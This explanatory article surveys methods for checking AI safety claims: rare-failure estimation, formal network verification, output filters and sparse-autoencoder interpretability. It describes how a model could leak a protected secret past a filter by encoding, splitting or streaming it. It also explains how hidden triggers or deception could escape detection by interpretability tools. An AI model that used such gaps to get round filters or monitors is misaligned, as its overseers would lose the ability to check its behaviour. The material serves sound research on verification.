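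Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled 100 to 500 answers to each question and searched them for a keyword, the average error was only about a factor of 1.5. The deployments were never more than 1,000 times larger than the test sets, and their questions came from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users start asking different questions or attackers adapt.

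Sampling answers for every question is expensive, and much of the follow-up work in 2026 tries to make it cheaper. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, collect answers from that version, and correct for having used the wrong model. If h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer x and 0 for a harmless one, their estimate is the average of

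h(x) × (probability of x under the original model ÷ probability of x under the unsafe version).

Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version fails half the time. The failures then have an average weight of 1/5,000. Since half of the samples are failures, the estimate is ½ × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000, which is the original's true failure rate. The tester can estimate this rate well because 1,000 samples from the unsafe version contain hundreds of failures, while 1,000 from the original would probably contain none. In the experiments, the method matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also used it to estimate the probability of harmful answers in general, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly had to use the probability of a fixed sentence instead.

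The correction works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains what goes wrong when a kind of failure that matters in the original is very unlikely in the unsafe version. Most samples miss that failure, so the estimate is too low. Occasionally the failure does turn up, with an enormous weight, and the estimate jumps. Observing many failures therefore doesn't prove that the estimate is good.

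Reichherzer and colleagues derive their unsafe version from the safety training. They compare a model's next-token probabilities before and after the training, then shift them in the opposite direction until failures are common. From about 1,000 graded answers from this altered model, they calculate how fast the failure rate changes with the size of the shift, and extrapolate back to the real model. In one test, they ask for code that compares two passwords without leaking information through its running time. The model writes an ordinary comparison, which does leak information, so rarely that 2,000 attempts typically contain no failure. Direct counting took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that the training had made these failures rarer.

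In 37 of 41 such cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues say that extending a hand-fitted line as far as they do in their opening example would normally be reckless, and that the result was right partly by luck. The full procedure is more careful, but it still assumes that the slope stays roughly the same on the way back.

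These two methods need access to the model's weights or its token probabilities, which an outside tester often lacks. A third method, from *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), samples only from the original model and uses its internal signals to decide which half-finished answers to continue. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need only the model's answers. They split a rare event into stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a much longer one, and so on for five stages, the final stage has a probability of 10⁻⁵, although no single stage was rare. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution,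 built to make the probabilities well defined, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The shop could use such estimates to help compare two models, but not to learn how often its own customers will see a failure.

All of these methods need fewer samples because they assume something about failures that nobody has counted, either that a fitted line continues or that an altered model fails like the original. Researchers can check the assumption only where counting failures directly is still practical, which in these studies means rates of roughly one in 100,000 and above. A rate of one in a billion is 10,000 times lower. A hidden trigger is an even bigger problem for a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. If none of the test questions contains the trigger, the ten highest probabilities come from questions unrelated to it, and the line fitted to them can still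 look perfectly straight.

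## Proving a property for every input without listing the inputs

Testing can show that a network never fails only if there are few enough inputs to try them all. A proof can show this for larger sets of inputs if it deals with many inputs at once. Automated verifiers do this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If an input can be anything from 0 to 1, the verifier works out a range of values for each neuron, layer by layer, and ends with a range that contains every possible output. If the whole output range is acceptable, the property holds for every input.

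### A network with two neurons

The function that replaces negative totals with zero is known as ReLU, so ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron that uses it is *on* when its total is positive and *off* when it is not. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere from 0 to 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that the output y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first tries ranges alone:

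1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This doesn't prove the claim, but it doesn't refute it either. The upper limit is 2 only because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. In fact h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only in the opposite situation. To recover the connection, the verifier splits the problem according to whether the first neuron is on or off:

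- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 1.

Every pair of inputs falls under at least one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 1. This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. If the claim had been y ≤ 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. For a ReLU network, enough splitting into cases always leads to a proof or a counterexample, because once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula, and finding its largest value over a range is a routine calculation.

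A verifier can also split the inputs. If it halves both input ranges, it gets four squares, and ranges alone give y ≤ 1 on each of them. This works well with two inputs, but a small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

Splitting takes time, so good verifiers start with tighter bounds. Instead of recording only that h₁ is at most 1, they record a straight line that lies above it. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

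y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the claim follows without any splitting. In larger networks the bounds from the lines are usually loose, so the verifier splits on a neuron that could still be on or off, computes tighter bounds for each case and repeats. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the year's best tools combine linear bounds with splitting in this way and run on graphics processors. The procedure uses every weight that affects the result but neither needs nor produces a human-readable explanation of the network.

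### How many cases there can be

If each of n neurons can be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. But many combinations are impossible, and knowing whether one neuron is on or off often determines the state of others, as it did in the example.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried this on 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, built as a prototype for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five recommendations, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". For example, the researchers proved that 42 of the networks never recommend "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the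 rest. The proofs could still be slow. One property took an average of 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. For another property, the program found an input on which a network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one may be hard. A fast method for finding counterexamples in every ReLU network would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast general solution. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

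Their proof builds networks out of logic puzzles. A puzzle of the type known as 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the solver has to make each letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values of the three parts of a condition. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for each of m conditions and add up the results. The total reaches m only if all the conditions hold at once, so proving that the output always stays below m amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. (Some extra neurons deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

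The theorem is about the hardest networks, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 letters, and four tools solved all of them. The theorem also gives no way to tell in advance whether a network will be easy to verify. Two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. Another set of tasks in the competition contains networks rewritten to give the same outputs with more neurons left undecided, which makes the same property harder to prove.

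Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way that classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could also prove that no small change to the pixels alters the correct answer. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the share with a proof fell to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, up from 6.6%, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

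### What verifiers can handle

The competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each team chooses from a few rented computers that cost the same, and the best equipped has one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and there were thirteen in 2026. α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won both years. In 2026 it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

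These are some of the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues. "Decided" counts both proofs and counterexamples.

| Network | Number of weights | Property | Time limit per task | Decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Right kind of recommendation over a range of positions and speeds | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions in every state within fixed limits | under 2 minutes on average | 12 of 12 |
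| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Limited changes to one or more pixels don't alter the answer | about 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't alter the answer | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 (see below) |

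Tools for verifying the aircraft networks have improved greatly since 2017, when some of the proofs took hours or days. Three tools now decide every property within the time limit, many in a few seconds.

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet the winning tool proved every property of VGG16. A property about one photograph and slightly altered copies of it has a very small domain, in which most neurons either stay on or stay off. Such a proof covers every input in that domain but does not extend to other photographs. Proofs about large regions of the input space exist mainly for networks with only a few inputs, such as those for aircraft and control systems.

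Transformers are harder because of attention. An attention head multiplies activations together and then applies *softmax*, which uses exponentials to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. Splitting on whether a neuron is on or off doesn't make these operations linear, so the verifier has to enclose curves between straight lines, and the looseness of these bounds accumulates from layer to layer. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, use a simpler rescaling step than usual, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 tasks undecided. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs confirmation. The transformers' designers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining tasks may not expose a verifier that claims false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong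 or unsupported answers on other tasks.

Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the slack. *Vertex-Softmax* aims for tighter bounds by optimising softmax exactly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives rules for carrying bounds through pretrained language models up to about the size of GPT-2, but only for inputs in a limited neighbourhood. Under these rules, softmax and the rescaling steps still introduce approximations.

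The largest current models are far beyond this. Their developers rarely publish sizes, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020, over a thousand times as many as VGG16 and two million times as many as the competition's transformers. The domain is also much larger, since claim B, that no input of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model output a secret string, covers all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts rather than the neighbourhood of one. The network also runs once for each token of a reply, so a proof about the reply has to cover hundreds of runs. No result from the competition suggests that a verifier could prove claim B directly for such a model.

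Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which still finished fourth, and one from the winner, on a set of tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A subtler problem is that many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds at every step, so rounding can push an output that is very close to the limit past it. The competition's long-term goal is for tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

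### Certificates from random noise

When a network is too large for exact verification, a statistical method can sometimes give a weaker guarantee. *Randomised smoothing* builds a new classifier around an existing one. Given an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

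Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a shift is safe. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability p above one half, then the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5 and the winning answer appears on at least 84% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and R is about 0.5. This guarantee covers infinitely many altered images, and we only need to run the network to get it.

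The guarantee is statistical because p is estimated by sampling. The user picks an acceptable chance of overestimating p, say one in 1,000, which is also the chance that the certificate is wrong. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the original classifier may still be easy to fool. It also covers only small changes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier that was correct and certified at R = 0.5 for 49% of images. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, would move each value by about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Two of the tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer a different sampling method for larger networks, but its guarantees are also only probabilistic.

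It isn't obvious what counts as a small change to text. Deleting the word "not" changes one token and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase can change every token.

### Proving claim B from outside the network

The gatekeeper for claim B is a filter that blocks any reply containing the secret, s. It allows a much easier proof, which treats the network as a box that might output anything. If a reply contains s, the filter replaces it with "I can't help with that", which doesn't contain s. Otherwise, the filter sends the reply unchanged. So no input makes the system output s, for any network of any size. This proof has complete input coverage with no mechanism coverage.

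Writing out the proof helps to find small details of the filter that matter. Suppose a programmer deletes the secret from the reply instead of blocking the reply. If the secret is "tiger" and the model writes "titigerger", deleting "tiger" leaves "tiger". The first case of the proof no longer works, because the text that remains after a deletion may contain s. Many chat services also display a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks each piece separately will miss a secret that starts in one piece and ends in the next, so it has to hold back enough text to check the whole string. The proof covers only what passes through the filter, so if the model can also send e-mails or write files, those need the same check.

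Even a correct filter enforces only the literal wording of claim B, so the model can still reveal the secret by encoding it or splitting it into two halves. Blocking a reply can also leak information, because a user who gets the model to repeat a guess learns that the guess was right if the reply is blocked. This helps little if the secret is long and random.

The owner of the secret wants a filter that blocks every reply from which a reader could work out the secret. Whether a reply gives the secret away depends on its meaning, which no simple text search can judge. One could train a second network to judge meaning and then verify that network, which may be small enough for current tools. A set of tasks in the 2026 competition follows this idea, and its designers suggest that such verified networks could screen inputs for larger language systems. They paraphrased sentences such as questions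 about whether the user is talking to a robot. They then used an existing language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, around the paraphrases of each sentence. The verifier had to prove that a classifier with 4,000 weights gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Two tools decided all 1,080 boxes, with proofs for 418 and counterexamples for 662.

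Each of the 418 proofs covers infinitely many points, but those points only loosely match the sentences people write. A paraphrase that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The language model that turns sentences into numbers is much larger than the classifier, and no one has proved that it puts sentences with the same meaning close together. To prove that, someone would first have to define "the same meaning" precisely, which brings back the specification problem.

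A password's owner can avoid the question of what the model's replies mean by not giving the model the password. If a separate program stores the password, checks what the user types and tells the model only "correct" or "incorrect", the model can't reveal more than those answers contain, however it encodes its replies. The proof is then about which information reaches the model, which a programmer can check by reading a short piece of code. This approach fails for harmful medical advice, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to give good advice.

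## Splitting a network into understandable parts

An automated verifier can prove a property of a small network by using every weight without explaining any of them. This doesn't help with claim C, that the model pursues no hidden objective, because nobody can state that claim as a property of the outputs. Researchers who want to examine the mechanism instead have to decide what its parts are. Ideally, each part could be described in a sentence or two, and the parts together would account for everything the network computes. No one has yet found a set of parts that meets both conditions for a large model.

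The obvious way to split a network is into neurons, because finding them requires no training and the neurons in an MLP together account for everything it computes. But in 2023 OpenAI used an automated test and found good explanations for only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. Results like this helped turn much of the field towards features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

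Let x be the list of activations for one token at one place in a model, such as the output of one MLP. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a much longer list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from it:

f = ReLU(Ax + a),  x̂ = Bf + b.

Each column of the matrix B is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding entry of f is how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts A, a, B and b over a large sample of text to make the following as small as possible on average:

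‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the *reconstruction error*, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The rest is a *sparsity penalty*, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets how large the penalty is. Researchers keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

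Suppose there are two activations, with values 3 and 4, and λ is 0.1. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild them exactly with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 0.7. If it also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can use that feature alone at strength 5, at a penalty of 0.5. Training therefore favours a dictionary that contains this direction if the combination is common. It also favours a strength slightly below the correct one. At 4.95, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495, for a total of 0.4975 instead of 0.5. Many newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths for each token.

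The SAE doesn't label its features, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and guesses what they have in common. Researchers can test the guess by changing the feature's strength and running the rest of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes scaling features this way to control how biased a model's output is. A label can be too simple. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) notes that a feature researchers had labeled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection.

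### The unexplained remainder

The difference x − x̂ is the *unexplained remainder*, the part of the activations that the features leave out. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs used fewer than 300 features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in the sample Anthropic checked.

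In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. Errors in the reconstructions made GPT-4 predict text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Researchers still use SAEs on newer models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts SAEs for the open models Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

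For verification, what the remainder contains matters more than its size. Adding a rare feature to the dictionary barely reduces the training error, so training may leave it out. If a feature has strength 10 but appears on one token in a million, omitting it raises the average squared error by only 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. A hidden trigger is this kind of feature, so an SAE that explained 99.9% of the variance on ordinary text could still miss it.

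An SAE may also miss features because its method of recovering them is crude. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, compares two ways to recover overlapping features. In theoretical models, a single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of active features. A slower search for the sparsest explanation needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number. For 20 active features, the widths are roughly 400 and 20, ignoring constant factors. An SAE is closer to the linear map, since it multiplies by one matrix and sets negative results to zero. The theory also assumes that the features are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them from the activations.

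### Splitting, absorption and different seeds

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the features are the ones the network uses. When researchers make a dictionary larger, one feature often splits into several. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) found a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, in a small dictionary. A larger dictionary for the same network had three, one of which responded mainly to digits and another mainly to letters. The method doesn't determine which dictionary size gives the right list of features.

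*Absorption* is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) reports a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", because the feature for "short" had taken over the information about the first letter.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles and both should have strength 1. Using both features gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same activations with strength √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, even though this leaves the "starts with S" feature with an exception for "short" that nobody would guess from its label. A feature labelled "deception" could have similar exceptions, so the model could be deceiving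 someone even when that feature is inactive.

The dictionary also depends on the *seed*, which determines the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. About 30% of the features were shared. The others might still be real properties of the network, since a dictionary can hold only some of them, but in that case no single dictionary lists all the network's parts.

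Some concepts may not fit a list of directions. Language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, for example. An SAE might split that circle into seven separate features without recording that Sunday is next to Monday. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* argues that SAEs identify features but don't capture how the network combines them, and reports that features with several meanings persist even when the reconstruction is good. Good scores on the usual measures can also mislead because SAEs produce features that look meaningful even when trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

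### Whether SAE features are useful

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. They compared a classifier built on a few SAE features with a linear probe on the activations themselves.

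The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. The classifier built on SAE features fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE on chat conversations closed about half the gap. The team concluded that it should move away from basic research on SAEs but keep them as one tool among others. It did find them useful for spotting flaws in datasets.

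The result surprised people who had expected features to generalise better because they correspond to concepts, but it agreed with other evidence. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that SAEs do worse than even simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model's activations and steering its output. It also complains more broadly that training an SAE is more art than science.

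Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in June 2025 with *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, arguing that the negative results concern tasks in which the researcher already knows what to look for. A researcher with labelled examples of harmful prompts can train a probe, but one who doesn't know what might be wrong with a model has no labels to train it on. In that case, a list of features may suggest where to look.

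This is a fair answer, and it applies to claim C because nobody knows in advance what a hidden objective would be. But discovery requires much less than verification. An SAE is useful for discovery if one feature in a thousand leads to something important. That isn't enough to verify that the model has no hidden objective, because that claim depends on what the dictionary omitted.

### Transcoders and pieces of the weights

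An SAE describes the activations at one point but doesn't explain how the network computed them. A *transcoder* is a similar network that imitates a computation. It takes the input of an MLP, turns it into a few active features, and predicts the MLP's output from them. If M(x) is the real output and T(x) the prediction, the training loss is

‖M(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

A transcoder replaces an MLP's neurons with sparse features, so a researcher can multiply its weights together to see how strongly a feature in one layer promotes a feature in a later one. This makes transcoders convenient for tracing circuits. They have the same kinds of faults as SAEs, and they may also compute the right output in a different way from the original MLP.

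*Parameter decomposition* splits up the weights themselves. A layer's weights form a matrix, and the method writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The piece with the 2s responds only to the sum of the layer's two inputs, and the other piece responds only to their difference. If both inputs are 1, the full matrix gives 4 and 4. The sum piece also gives 4 and 4, while the difference piece gives 0 and 0, so deleting the difference piece wouldn't change the output for this input.

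The same matrix can be written as a sum in endlessly many other ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. The 2025 version, by Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, an American company that specialises in interpretability, works roughly like this:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of many simple pieces, and penalise any difference between the sum and the original.
2. For each input, have a small helper network give every piece an importance between 0 and 1.
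3. Weaken the pieces by random amounts. A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and nothing.
4. Run the weakened network and penalise any change in its output. Also penalise high importance, so that each input relies on as few pieces as possible.

If training succeeds, the pieces add up to the actual weights, without the remainder that an SAE leaves. Goodfire's researchers first demonstrated the method on small artificial networks, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq and colleagues, May 2026) applied it to language models. However, the importance of a piece depends on the inputs used in training. A piece used only when a secret trigger appears would look unimportant on all ordinary text. It would still be in the list, but a researcher would have to work out its purpose without an example of its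 use.

### Training a model to be readable

A developer could instead train a model from the start to have parts that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI trained models while forcing most of their weights to be zero, as many as 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest ones. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so the network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

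One task was to end a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that started it. After removing everything the model didn't need for this task, the researchers could understand the circuit that remained, which has about a dozen parts. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models.

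OpenAI estimated that its sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models with similar abilities, and it had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researcher Leo Gao said the model was at most as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, though t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* (2025) adds that nobody had compared the two directly. A sparse model might be good enough for a narrow job such as screening messages. But understanding it doesn't verify a larger model used alongside it, unless someone can show that the two compute their answers in the same way.

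### The argument over neurons in October 2026

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay arguing that the field had given up on neurons for bad reasons. Cammarata had helped create the view he now opposed. He co-authored a well-known 2020 article that described a neuron responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2023 he started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

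The essay returns to the cat and car neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann or a snail. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

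Cammarata calls the general pattern *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones. In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the essay and the reactions to it, quotes another example from a large language model. The neuron responded to "pr", to some strings of base64 and to some Bengali text. The base64, when decoded, and the Bengali, when translated, also contained "pr" words.

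Under superposition, neurons would instead mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata blames the earlier evidence for superposition on poor tools, small or badly designed models, and researchers who expected each neuron to match a noun. He finds it more useful to ask what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it blocks.

Explanations like these are risky because a clever person can find something in common between almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a sympathetic essay, gives the invented example of a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. Researchers can test such an explanation by using it to predict new cases. A neuron that detected Italian products should respond to Italian ceramics but not to similar ceramics from Spain. The V-shape explanation does well on this kind of test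 because it fits pool tables as well as the animals and cars, and it explains the negative response to round shapes.

The neuron is only one example. The claim about language models rests on an audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its *neuron poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

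A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In Qwen3-32B and many other current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same input, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The texts that push it up may be quite different from the texts that push it down, so the audit treats the two ends separately. To audit a neuron, a researcher generally collects the texts that move it furthest, proposes a description, and judges how well it fits. Cammarata did this kind of work with the help of AI tools. HeadTopics notes that the audit's percentages depend on the thresholds chosen. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and has promised a technical companion paper. No one had peer-reviewed the results when the argument began.

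### Why 90% is not comparable with 1.7%

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, though many readers thought they showed a rise in the share of understandable neurons. The 1.7% was for a different model, GPT-2 XL, and counted whole neurons, while the 90% counted poles, the two ends of a neuron's range. If a neuron responds to French text at one end and to street names at the other, counting by pole gives two successes, while counting by neuron might give one failure. Even if 90% of poles have a single role, as few as 80% of neurons may have a single role at each end.

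The standard was also different. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a model then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, the source of the 1.7% figure.

A correct description can fail that test. Suppose a neuron responds to four texts about refunds with activations of 2, 2, 2 and 14, and to four other texts with 0. The description "refunds" is correct for all eight texts. But if it is used to predict 5 for each refund text and 0 for the others, the predictions capture only about 32% of the variance, because the description doesn't distinguish the refund text that scored 14 from the three that scored 2. The neuron fails the 2023 test but could pass an audit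 that requires one main job.

The fairest comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata went back to it with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times. Sampling error could be about 4 percentage points, so it isn't the main uncertainty. The model hasn't changed since 2019, so better tools and a more lenient standard must explain the whole rise from 1.7%. It's unclear how much each contributed, and someone would have to apply the old test with the new tools to find out.

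### What the critics object to

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look to him like mixtures. This matters most for the offshoots, because a neuron whose main function is harmless can have a harmful minor one, and a search for hidden behaviour has to cover both.

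Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. MIT Technology Review reported both objections, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

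Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because they measure different things. Each neuron in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights. A label such as "V shapes" or "refunds" describes roughly when a neuron is active, but it doesn't explain most of those 3,200 weights. Neuron labels also leave out attention heads, which hold about a third of the weights in the model's layers.

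Readable neurons wouldn't eliminate superposition either. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream that has only 1,600 numbers for each token, so if most of them have different functions, their contributions have to overlap there. Compression inside an MLP is also possible in principle. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons learned to imitate a layer of 8,192 sparsely active ones with an error of about 8% on a normalised scale. This result doesn't show whether ordinary training leads to the same kind of compression.

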